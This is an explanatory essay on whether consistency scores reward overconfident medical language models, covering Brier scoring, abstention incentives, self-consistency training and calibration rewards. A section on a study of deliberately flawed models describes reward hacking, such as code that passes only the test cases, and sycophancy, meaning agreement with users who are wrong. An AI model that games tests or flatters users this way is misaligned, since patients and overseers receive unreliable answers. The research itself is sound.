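Suppose a man has a sore, slightly swollen calf. Of every 100 patients with the same symptoms and history, 60 have a muscle strain (diagnosis A) and 40 have a blood clot in a deep vein (diagnosis B). An ultrasound scan would show which he has, but he hasn't had one.

Imagine three models that have all learned these odds. One picks a diagnosis at random in the same proportions, so it answers "strain" in 60% of runs and "clot" in 40%. The probability that two of its runs agree is

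0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

The model's answer is right if it is "strain" for a patient with a strain or "clot" for a patient with a clot, which also happens 52% of the time. Another model always answers "strain", and another always answers "60% strain, 40% clot".

| What the model does | Two runs agree | Diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random, 60/40 | 52% | 52% |
| Always answers "strain" | 100% | 60% |
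| Always answers "60% strain, 40% clot" | 100% | 60%, counting the likelier diagnosis as its answer |

Always answering "strain" instead of picking at random raises agreement by 48 points and accuracy by 8, without any new information. Accuracy rises because a model that must name one diagnosis does best by naming the likelier one. But a model that always answered "clot" would also score 100% on agreement, while being right for only 40% of patients.

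For some patients, varied answers reflect the evidence better than a single repeated one. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a patient whose only symptoms are vague, such as fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia should then have similar probabilities, so a model's sampled answers should disagree. The paper also points out that agreement between samples shows an answer's probability relative to the model's other answers, which may differ from its real-world probability.

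### Scoring the probability instead of the answer

The *Brier score* is a standard way to mark a stated probability. If *q* is the stated probability that the man has a strain, and *o* is 1 if he has one and 0 if he doesn't, then

Brier score = (q − o)²

Lower is better. A model that states 60% scores 0.16 if the patient has a strain and 0.36 if he has a clot. Its average over many such patients is

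0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

A model that always says it is certain the patient has a strain scores 0 for the 60% of patients who do and 1 for the other 40%, an average of 0.40. A model that says it is 95% sure of a strain averages 0.36. A model that picks its answer at random and claims certainty each time does worst, averaging 0.48.

In general, if the true probability is *p*, the average score is

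p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) depends only on how uncertain the diagnosis is, so the model's reply cannot reduce it. The other term is zero only when the stated probability equals the true one. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% therefore expects the best score from saying 60%. A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. A consistency score is not one, because a model can get full marks by repeating either "60% strain" or "100% strain".

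The Brier score also penalises inconsistent probabilities. Suppose the model states 40%, 60% and 80% in response to three fair wordings of the man's question. If q̄ is the average of the stated probabilities, the expected score becomes

p(1 − p) + (q̄ − p)² + variance of the stated probabilities

The variance here is 0.027, so the score rises from 0.24 to about 0.27, which is still much better than the 0.40 for claiming certainty in every wording. Consistency and calibration therefore conflict only when the model has to give a point answer. A model that states probabilities can be fully consistent without hiding any uncertainty, and a Brier score rewards both consistency and calibration.

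However, a Brier score requires knowing what was wrong with each patient. It also requires many patients, since one man's scan result cannot show whether 60% was the right probability.

### Is it overconfident to always answer "strain"?

Always answering "strain" is correct if the answer means only that a strain is more likely than a clot. It becomes overconfident if the model adds that the man definitely has a strain, or if a reader takes the repetition as a sign of certainty.

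Hariprasad describes how a reader might make this mistake. A physician asks about a patient in several ways, gets "pulmonary embolism" each time, and concludes that the model must be confident. The patient actually has pneumonia. The example is plausible, but Hariprasad did not test whether physicians reason this way.

Such a misreading could be dangerous for the man with the sore calf, because a clot in the leg can travel to the lungs and kill him. A 40% chance of a clot is a strong reason to scan, but a doctor who reads "strain" five times, instead of "60% strain, 40% clot", might send him home without one.

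### When the favoured answer is wrong

The case is worse when a question has a settled answer and the model favours the wrong one. Suppose a model answers the apixaban question with "fine" in 60% of runs and "avoid", the correct advice, in 40%. Someone who asks five times has a 92% chance of seeing "avoid" at least once. If the model instead always gives its favoured answer, its agreement rises from 52% to 100%, but its accuracy falls from 40% to zero and asking again no longer reveals any doubt.

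A rise in overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 two-option questions, gives one answer 60% of the time and the other 40% on each question, and the answer it gives more often is correct on 60 of them.

| | Right answers in one run | Questions wrong in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random, 60/40 | 52 on average | About 4 |
| Always gives the favoured answer | 60 | 40 |

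Accuracy and consistency both improve, but the number of stable errors rises from about 4 to 40.

Hariprasad found that Gemma 2 gave the same wrong answer under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 MedQA questions. One of these questions described a 38-year-old woman with chest pain that comes on at rest, wakes her at night, and lasts 10 to 15 minutes. These are signs of Prinzmetal angina, in which a heart artery goes into spasm. The right answer was isosorbide dinitrate, which relaxes the artery. All five times, Gemma 2 chose propranolol, which can make the spasms worse.

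The published percentages also show that Gemma 2 was no more likely to be correct when it gave the same answer under all five prompt styles. It did so on 127 questions and was right on 50 of them, or 39%. On the other 73 questions, its most common answer was right 30 times, or 41%.

These errors are stable, but the study does not show that Gemma 2 was overconfident. Hariprasad writes that the model gave wrong answers "with high confidence" but did not measure its confidence. At temperature 0, a model can give the same answer every time even when another answer is almost as likely. Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 may have inherited systematic errors from the larger model that helped train it, such as a bias toward options in certain positions. Repeating the test with the options shuffled would help check for that bias.

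### Do more consistent frontier models make more mistakes?

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) looked for a link between consistency and clinical mistakes in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They measured consistency by whether a model agrees with its own earlier work. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the rewritten question.

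MedMistakes-Validated is a set of clinical cases paired with model errors that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models tended to reproduce more of these errors, even after allowing for their accuracy on MedQA. The coefficient was 1.116 (p = 0.036), so a model scoring 0.2 higher on consistency had about 25% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The link appeared only when comparing the ten models with each other, and they differ in many other ways. Within a single model, the medical concepts it handled more consistently were not clearly more prone to mistakes (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66).

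The link between consistency and clinical mistakes also became much weaker without one of the consistency tests, which checks whether a model will write and then endorse an answer with incomplete reasoning. Some of the clinical mistakes involved leaving out safety warnings or follow-up steps, which is a similar fault, so part of the link may be built into the measure. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that the analysis is observational and that their score may partly reflect models' tendency to say yes. The study suggests that consistency is a poor guide to which frontier model is safer, but it gives no reason to think that making a model more consistent causes mistakes.

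### The same words every time

A model can describe its uncertainty consistently but badly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well nine models put numerical predictions into words. Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, presented as the output of a separate prediction program. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

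The researchers generated 100 sets of estimates by combining ten levels of likelihood with ten levels of spread. They presented each set in six scenarios, including a cancer prediction and the risk of a severe drug reaction. They ran each prompt ten times on every model at each of ten temperatures.

The consistency score is the share of pairs of replies to the same prompt that match. The calibration score measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers, and it drops if the model leaves some of the phrases unused. This is narrower than the usual meaning of calibration, because there are no actual outcomes to compare the answers with. Both scores run from 0 to 1. These are the results for six of the models.

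| Model | Likelihood: consistency | Likelihood: calibration | Certainty: consistency | Certainty: calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

On likelihood, DeepSeek R1 7B was the second most consistent of the nine models and the worst calibrated. Qwen3 32B was less consistent than most but the second best calibrated. GPT-5.4 did very well on both measures, and its phrases closely matched the probabilities experts attach to them. High consistency can therefore go with either good or bad calibration.

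The scores for certainty were low for every model, including GPT-5.4. The models mostly used a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", however widely the estimates were spread. Stating the likelihood and the spread parameter in the prompt did not help, so the low scores were probably not caused by difficulty working them out from the list.

But the scoring method is partly responsible. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues ranked the predictions by that spread parameter, which acts like the amount of data behind a prediction. Estimates centred on 55% with a parameter of 150 have a standard deviation of about 4.0 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for estimates centred on 5% with a parameter of 50. The calibration score therefore counts the first set as more certain, even though its estimates are more spread out. When they ranked the predictions by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score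 rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

The penalty for unused phrases is also questionable. A model that used only three of the seven phrases could not score above 0.56, even if it ordered every prediction correctly. Yet the widest set of estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 points, so "completely uncertain" would have been a poor description of any set. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cautious language may have been appropriate.

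Raising the temperature made most models less consistent but slightly improved their calibration scores, partly because the models used a wider range of phrases. A developer who chose the temperature by consistency alone would therefore get slightly worse calibration.

The study shows that a tester who sees the same description of uncertainty on every run still has to check whether that description changes when the evidence does. It doesn't show whether the models can judge their own medical knowledge, because they were describing numbers that someone had given them.

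### When "I don't know" counts as a failure

The format of a test can make this problem worse by discarding the uncertainty in a reply before it is scored. Hariprasad's software kept only the first option letter in a reply, so it would have recorded "60% A, 40% B" as A, the same as a plain "A". If a model had replied that the question could not be settled without a scan, that would have counted as a failure to follow instructions.

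Most tests of accuracy also discourage such replies. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that if a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model never maximises its expected score by abstaining. For the man with the sore calf, "strain" earns 0.6 points on average, while "I can't tell without a scan" earns nothing. Of the ten popular general benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

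*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

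The same article tests a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so they would have scored worse on an ordinary leaderboard.

In the calf example, the model that picks at random abstains 48% of the time if it uses this safeguard. Its wrong answers fall from 48% to 24%, but its right answers also fall, from 52% to 28%. The safeguard can only work if the model's answers vary when it is unsure. A model that always answers "strain" never triggers it and is wrong for 40% of patients. Rewarding consistent point answers could therefore remove a warning sign that other safety checks rely on.

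An obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, but the penalty has to be large enough. If a right answer earns *a* points and a wrong one loses *b*, answering beats abstaining whenever the chance of being right exceeds

b / (a + b)

On the MIR, the exam for specialist medical training in Spain, a model gains by abstaining only when its answer has less than a 25% chance of being right. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) found that even the answers its models were least confident about were right about a third of the time. Abstaining therefore never helped them, and the exam could not reward a model for knowing which of its answers were doubtful.

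In the calf example, if a right answer earns one point, abstaining beats answering "strain" only when a wrong answer loses more than 1.5 points. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in the prompt so that a model can adjust to it. For example, the rule could be to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. Under that rule, answering "strain" would lose 0.6 points on average.

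In the 2026 experiment, the safeguard improved all four models' scores once the prompt stated the rule. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. This is good evidence that frontier models from late 2025 answered questions about obscure facts too readily. They may do better on medical questions, where training data is more plentiful.

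A score that gives credit for abstaining still doesn't measure everything a patient needs. "I don't know" leaves out the 60/40 split just as "strain" does, and the man needs to hear that a clot is likely enough to justify a scan.

### The case for testing consistency

Omar's main argument still holds that giving identical patients different care is a fault, whatever the right answer is. If two men with the same calf symptoms each consult the model that picks at random, one may get a scan and the other may not, though nothing about them justifies the difference. That is wrong even when medicine has no settled answer, which is where Charlie thought such tests were weakest.

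But a model can be fair without giving a single answer. If it tells both men "60% strain, 40% clot," it treats them equally and gives each a reason to get a scan.

Consistency also has practical benefits. Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that many systems ask a model to check its own work. An objection is more likely to identify a real error if the model applies the same standard when it writes a reply and when it checks it. Otherwise, the objection may reflect only a change in the standard.

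A consistent error is also easier for a tester to find and correct. If a model gives dangerous advice on apixaban every time, a pharmacist who checks the reply once will see it. If it gives that advice in 10% of runs, the pharmacist has a 90% chance of missing it with one check and a 35% chance with ten. The pharmacist can also confirm a repair more quickly when the error was consistent.

This benefit depends on someone checking the model's answers against known correct ones. Until then, a stable error reaches every patient who asks the question, while an error that appears in 10% of runs reaches a tenth of them. The argument is therefore strong for a hospital that audits its model this way and weak for a public chatbot that nobody audits.

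A low consistency score is more informative than a high one. If a model gives different point answers to fair rewordings, it is either reacting to irrelevant wording or failing to report its uncertainty, and both are worth fixing. A high score doesn't rule out ignorance or overconfidence. If there is an answer key, testers can publish the number of questions the model got wrong in every wording alongside its consistency score, without any extra runs.

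## What happens when models are trained to agree with themselves

Charlie warns that a consistency score can rank an overconfident model above a better calibrated one, and that training models to raise the score will make them more overconfident. The first claim has already been confirmed with simple arithmetic. The second is about the effects of training, so testing it requires experiments.

### Three ways to train for agreement

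In *majority-vote training*, the model answers the apixaban question many times, and the software treats the most common answer as correct. Replies that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Training then makes the rewarded replies more likely, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning when they run it on the questions they want answered, without an answer key.

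Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "avoid", in 60% of its replies and "fine" in the other 40%. A majority vote picks "avoid" 88% of the time with 33 replies and 98% with 101. Most training updates therefore favour "avoid", which makes the next vote more lopsided, until almost every reply is "avoid". If the model had started with 60% "fine", the same process would make almost every reply wrong.

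Larger votes don't solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse questions with two possible answers. If the model is right with probability ρ and the vote uses *m* replies, then

P(the vote misses the model's more common answer) ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

The limit shrinks quickly as *m* grows. But if the model's more common answer is wrong, extra replies only make that answer more certain to win the vote.

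*Low-entropy training* rewards the model for a narrower spread of probabilities instead of using a vote. Moving from 60/40 to 90/10 lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.47 bits, and the reward keeps rising until 100/0. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses such a reward and notes that it also works for long written replies, where a majority vote does not. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows mathematically that most such rewards, including the majority vote, sharpen the model's existing distribution.

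The third method trains the model to answer a reworded prompt as it answered the original. Suppose the model answers "avoid" 60% of the time when given the original wording and 30% of the time when given a chatty rewording. The software samples replies to the original and trains the model to give them to the chatty version. With enough samples, the model answers "avoid" 60% of the time to both versions, which removes the effect of the wording and preserves the uncertainty. But if the software trains the model on only the most likely reply to the original, the model moves to answering "avoid" 100% of the time to the chatty version.

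| Training target | What happens to the 60/40 split |
|---|---|
| The most common of many replies | Moves towards 100/0 |
| Lower entropy | Moves towards 100/0 |
| Replies sampled from the original wording | Stays 60/40, and the rewording comes to match it |
| The original wording's most likely reply | The rewording moves towards 100/0 |

Methods that sharpen the answer distributions get higher consistency scores. In this example, if the model answered each wording once before training, the two answers would match 46% of the time. Making both distributions 60/40 raises that only to 52%, while making both 100/0 raises it to 100%. A developer who cared only about the score would have little reason to choose the method that preserves the uncertainty.

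### Majority votes on medical questions

In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) tried majority-vote training on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on each set without showing it the correct answers, then had it answer every question 16 times. The average share of correct answers across the four sets rose from 63.5% to 67.1%, but the majority answer was no more accurate, and the replies became much less varied.

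Sharpening alone would produce roughly that pattern. More replies would match the favoured answer, as with always answering "strain" in the calf example, but that answer would be no better than before. Fan and colleagues call the result a collapse, which seems too strong because average accuracy rose on all four sets.

Some researchers blame the small number of answer options when training a model to agree with itself makes it less accurate. To test this, they trained a model on competition maths problems, once with free answers and once with four options. Accuracy rose steadily with free answers, but with four options it rose at first and then collapsed.

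Suppose the vote among 32 replies picks a wrong answer. If the replies are open-ended, perhaps 6 match that answer, 4 are right and 22 are wrong in other ways. Training wrongly rewards the 6 and wrongly denies the 4 a reward, but it correctly gives the other 22 none. With only two options, every wrong reply matches the chosen answer, so training rewards all the wrong replies and none of the right ones. A question such as "avoid or fine?" is therefore the worst case. Fan and colleagues ran this comparison only in maths, so applying it to medicine is an inference, though a reasonable one.

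*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. But majority-vote training can work very well when the model's most common answer is usually right. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) report that it raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points over the untrained models across 42 model-test pairs.

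Fan and colleagues got a larger gain on medical questions by replacing the vote with a separate medical model that scored each step of the reasoning. They used the lowest step score as the reward, and average accuracy reached 74.0%. The scoring model draws on clinical guidelines and medical literature, so it adds outside information to the training, which a vote among the model's own answers cannot do.

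### Does the model become more overconfident?

These results show that answers become more alike, but not how confidence changes. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The tester sorts answers into groups by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and 60% of its answers are right, its ECE is 0.30.

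The closest before-and-after experiments are not medical, and they do not reward the model for matching a majority vote. In the most careful one, *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 general knowledge questions and tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions. The model began with 96% average confidence and 57% accuracy. Because this left little room for confidence to rise, they first rescaled its probabilities so that it started out roughly calibrated, and they applied the same rescaling after training.

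| | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| ECE, with the original rescaling | 0.074 | 0.090 |
| Accuracy of the most confident fifth of answers | 86.7% | 80.0% |

Average confidence rose by about 5 points relative to accuracy. The change in expected calibration error (ECE) is small, but the fall in the last row would worry a clinician who acts only on the model's most confident answers.

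Sumit and colleagues also show that training on one's own answers doesn't have to cause this. In the 60/40 example, training on a sampled "avoid" pushes the model's score for "avoid" up in proportion to 0.4, the probability it has left to gain. Training on a sampled "fine" pushes that score down in proportion to 0.6. The average push is

0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0

Two details of the training procedure made the model's answers less varied. The software trained on each sampled answer twice, which made the model more likely to repeat that answer, and it left out the least likely tokens when sampling. The entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over four rounds. When the researchers used each answer once and sampled from the full distribution, entropy stayed flat, though they ran that version only once.

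A majority vote removes every minority answer, which discards far more than removing only the least likely tokens. It should therefore sharpen confidence more, although this experiment didn't test it. In a single run of a related method, Sumit and colleagues kept only the half of the answers the model was most confident in, and overconfidence got worse.

Less direct evidence points the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two small models criticise and revise their own answers over repeated rounds, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose. However, most of that experiment used prompting instead of training, and fine-tuning one of the models, Llama 2, improved its calibration. *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) found that older machine-learning systems became less calibrated when they learned from their own guesses, even as they got better at telling categories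 apart.

Training a model only to give correct answers can also make it overconfident. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that rewards Llama 3.1 8B only for being right. The model became more confident overall, and the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers shrank. Training for agreement differs in that it can raise confidence without any evidence that the answers are right.

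### Models with deliberate flaws

Africa and Mani (2026) asked in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* whether training for consistency makes bad behaviour worse. Both work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They deliberately trained flaws into seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, producing 108 flawed models.

The four flaws were:

- *reward hacking*, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases
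- *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one kind of bad advice, such as risky financial tips, leads to bad behaviour in general
- *sycophancy*, or agreeing with a user who is wrong
- reliance on a coincidence in the training data

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, none of which is a plain majority vote. Five use the model to produce new training answers. One takes three replies and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, and another keeps only answers that agree across formats. A third chooses among replies produced by different sampling methods, a fourth has the model revise its first draft, and a fifth has it grade its own reply. The remaining two train the model to treat a prompt with a misleading cue like the same prompt without it. *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) matches the model's replies to the two prompts, and *activation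 consistency training* (ACT) matches its internal activity.

| Flaw | Runs in which it decreased, first five methods | Average change with BCT | Average change with ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Coincidence in the data | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

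Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly decreased, and sycophancy mostly increased. The increase with BCT came from only 20 runs and could be chance. An increase in sycophancy is still surprising, because researchers designed BCT and ACT to stop misleading cues from swaying a model. Africa and Mani explain that earlier tests used ordinary models, whose answers to the prompts without the cue were usually sound. Their own models were already sycophantic, so the answers those models learned to copy were often sycophantic too.

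They also derive a condition for when choosing among replies makes a flaw more common. Suppose the software draws *k* replies, gives each a score *s*, and keeps the reply with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that a reply with score *s* shows the flaw. If η never falls as the score rises, selection cannot make the flaw less common and will generally make it more common, and a larger *k* strengthens the effect. If η never rises as the score rises, the reverse holds.

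Training a model on the replies it scores highest can reinforce wrong medical answers. Suppose the correct answer is "avoid", but a model answers "fine" 60% of the time and "avoid" 40% of the time, and each reply's score is the probability the model gives it. If the model generates three replies and the highest-scoring one is kept for training, "fine" is kept whenever it appears at least once, which happens 94% of the time. The training data would be 94% wrong, up from 60% for the model's original answers. If the model had answered "avoid" 60% of the time instead, selection would have cut the errors from 40% to 6%.

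In the experiments, though, this condition explained little. Replies with high scores were about as likely to show the flaw as replies with low scores, and training on a single unselected reply often reduced reward hacking just as well. Africa and Mani suspect that the main cause is a general shift in style and content from training on generated answers. Sycophancy may be an exception, because it did not increase when models trained on their own most likely replies without selection or revision, but it rose by 4.2 points when they kept the most probable of three replies and by 7.8 points when they revised their drafts.

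The results may not carry over to the chatbots that patients use. Sycophancy increased by 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training and hardly changed (−0.2 points) in the versions with it. The test also used arithmetic questions in which users proposed wrong common divisors. A medical equivalent would be a user writing, "I think ibuprofen is fine with apixaban, is that right?"

Africa and Mani did not measure medical calibration, so their study cannot confirm Charlie's warning, but it suggests a way the warning could come true. They propose that consistency training weakens flaws that vary from prompt to prompt and strengthens those that stay the same. Overconfidence may be one of the stable flaws, since Alkaeed and colleagues found that rewording a question barely changed a model's confidence even when it changed the answer. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by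 calculating ECE before and after each of the seven methods.

### The argument for optimising consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue for more of this kind of training. Their complaint is that developers usually judge each answer on its own. A sycophantic model can seem reasonable in every conversation, and the fault appears only when someone compares its answers to users with different opinions. They propose to maximise

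usual training objective + λ × average consistency score

where the score is 0 if a set of related answers is consistent and −1 if it isn't, and λ sets how much consistency matters.

Pres and colleagues keep the usual objective because a model could satisfy the consistency term in useless ways, for example by giving answers so cautious that they never conflict. They cite Africa and Mani's finding on sycophancy and don't argue that models should be perfectly consistent.

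They also count calibration as a form of self-consistency. In their version, the model first states its chance of answering a question correctly and then answers it many times. A proper scoring rule compares the stated chance with the share of correct answers. If a model answers "avoid" 60% of the time and "avoid" is right, its best forecast is 60%. Training the forecast this way doesn't require the model to give the same answer every time.

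This is a good objective, but it requires an answer key, and the main attraction of consistency training is that it doesn't need one. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot tell on its own which answers were right. Without a key, the training could only match the model's stated confidence to how often it gives each answer. A model that answered "fine" 60% of the time could then pass by stating 60% confidence in "fine", even if that was bad advice.

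### Rewarding accurate confidence

A more direct approach is to include confidence in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *c*. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (c − z)²

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

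p² − (c − p)²

For the man with the sore calf, "strain, 60% sure" has an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for "strain, 100% sure" and 0.16 for "clot, 40% sure". The reward is therefore highest for the likelier diagnosis, given with accurate confidence. The first term, *z*, is necessary because a model trained on the Brier score alone could get a perfect score by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

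In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) asked a model for its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it estimated its chance of solving the problem, and training compared this estimate with the share of its attempts that succeeded. After answering, it estimated the chance that this particular answer was right. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems and compared CALIBER with their own version of RLCR and with training that rewarded only correct answers. They also tested the models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on SimpleQA. Each table cell gives accuracy, then ECE for the final stated confidence.

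| Training | Maths | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 75.1%, 0.137 | 54.0%, 0.248 | 3.6%, 0.887 |
| Correct answers only | 83.3%, 0.162 | 59.9%, 0.400 | 5.1%, 0.942 |
| RLCR | 82.6%, 0.029 | 42.8%, 0.130 | 4.9%, 0.437 |
| CALIBER | 81.7%, 0.022 | 58.0%, 0.025 | 4.9%, 0.399 |

Rewarding only correct answers improved accuracy but worsened calibration on all three tests. Both calibration methods greatly reduced ECE, and CALIBER's accuracy was at most 2 points lower than that of rewarding correct answers alone. The maths results may make every method look slightly better than it is, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report.

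RLCR's accuracy on GPQA was 11 points lower than the untrained model's. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that methods like RLCR often lose accuracy as they improve calibration because they train both at once. That fits the GPQA result, but RLCR lost less than a point of accuracy on the maths problems.

Training can also fail because a model rarely states low confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies the model produces, so it had few chances to reward "30% sure".

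Their remedy, CalibSFT, comes before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each reply gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, a right reply gets 80% and a wrong one 30%. The researchers then train the model on equal numbers of replies at each confidence level. The model learns from the wrong replies when to state low confidence, but it doesn't learn to imitate their reasoning.

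Leaving out the wrong replies can ruin this kind of training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) used a filter that kept only questions Gemma 3 4B usually got right. Nearly every remaining confidence target was 95%, so the model could do best in training by answering "95%" to everything.

Wang and colleagues tested CalibSFT on Qwen3-8B. On eight maths tests, adding CalibSFT to RLCR reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2%. On eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which differed from the training questions, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182 and accuracy rose from 44.0% to 45.7%. They say RLCR failed to improve discrimination during training, but in their final results RLCR raised AUROC on the maths tests from 0.72 to 0.82, so the problem may be less severe than they suggest.

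None of these tests was medical, and calibration learned in one subject transfers only partly to another. On SimpleQA, even the CALIBER model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 40 points. A developer would therefore need to train and test on medical questions with known answers. For the many questions that Charlie thinks medicine cannot answer, the developer would have nothing to put in place of *z*.

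## Measuring whether the model's confidence is deserved

Suppose a model answers the apixaban question with "avoid ibuprofen, 80% sure". To check that figure, a tester needs a few hundred questions with known answers, a confidence value for each of the model's replies, and a way to compare those values with how often the replies are correct.

### Three sources of a confidence value

The simplest method is to send the model the question and its own answer, then ask for a confidence score from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot and produces a number that patients can understand, but models tend to choose from a narrow range of high numbers. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models played a clinician and rated each diagnosis from 1 to 5. They gave their leading diagnosis a 4 or 5 in 95.9–99.3% of conversations.

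A tester can also read token probabilities. The same researchers measured how each of six open models divided its probability among the candidate diagnoses before writing anything. These probabilities contained information that was missing from the ratings. After three turns of neutral follow-up from the patient, the models had dropped 12.9% of the diagnoses they were least certain of, compared with 2.0% of the most certain. When the patient disagreed without naming another illness, the figures were 75.3% and 46.0%. These results show which diagnoses a model is likely to abandon, but not which ones are wrong.

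Token probabilities are harder to use with models that reason before answering. OpenAI tells developers in its guide not to request them from GPT-6 Astra, and they can mislead even when they are available. A model that has just written "so the answer is B" will usually give B a probability close to 1, however poor its reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, on maths, science and general knowledge. In the 8-billion-parameter model, answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but less likely to be correct when it was on.

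The third source is agreement among samples. If eight of ten replies advise against ibuprofen, the confidence in "avoid" is 80%. This method works for closed models and doesn't require the model to state its confidence, but each question has to be asked ten times.

The tester should take all the values from runs with the same settings. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model whose token probabilities showed near-certainty in option D, while five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If D had a probability above 0.999 each time, five samples would almost never include three other options, so the two measurements probably used different settings, such as temperature.

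For models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, agreement among samples was usually better than the other two sources at separating right from wrong answers to open-ended diagnosis and treatment questions. Stated confidence was nearly always too high. Most of the measures worked better for diagnosis than for treatment, perhaps because several treatments can be reasonable when the answer key accepts only one. Measuring agreement by embedding similarity ranked answers well, but the values clustered too close to 1 to be read as probabilities. Counting matching replies gave more realistic values.

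### Counting meanings instead of sentences

Written replies rarely match word for word, so the tester has to decide which ones count as agreeing. Suppose five runs of the apixaban question produce these replies:

- "Avoid ibuprofen."
- "She shouldn't take ibuprofen."
- "Ibuprofen isn't safe for her."
- "Ibuprofen is fine for a few days."
- "She can take ibuprofen for a few days."

All five texts are different, so their entropy is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the highest possible value for five replies. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of the replies after grouping them by meaning. Here one group has three replies and the other has two, which gives 0.97 bits. If all five replies had advised against ibuprofen in different words, the semantic entropy would be 0.

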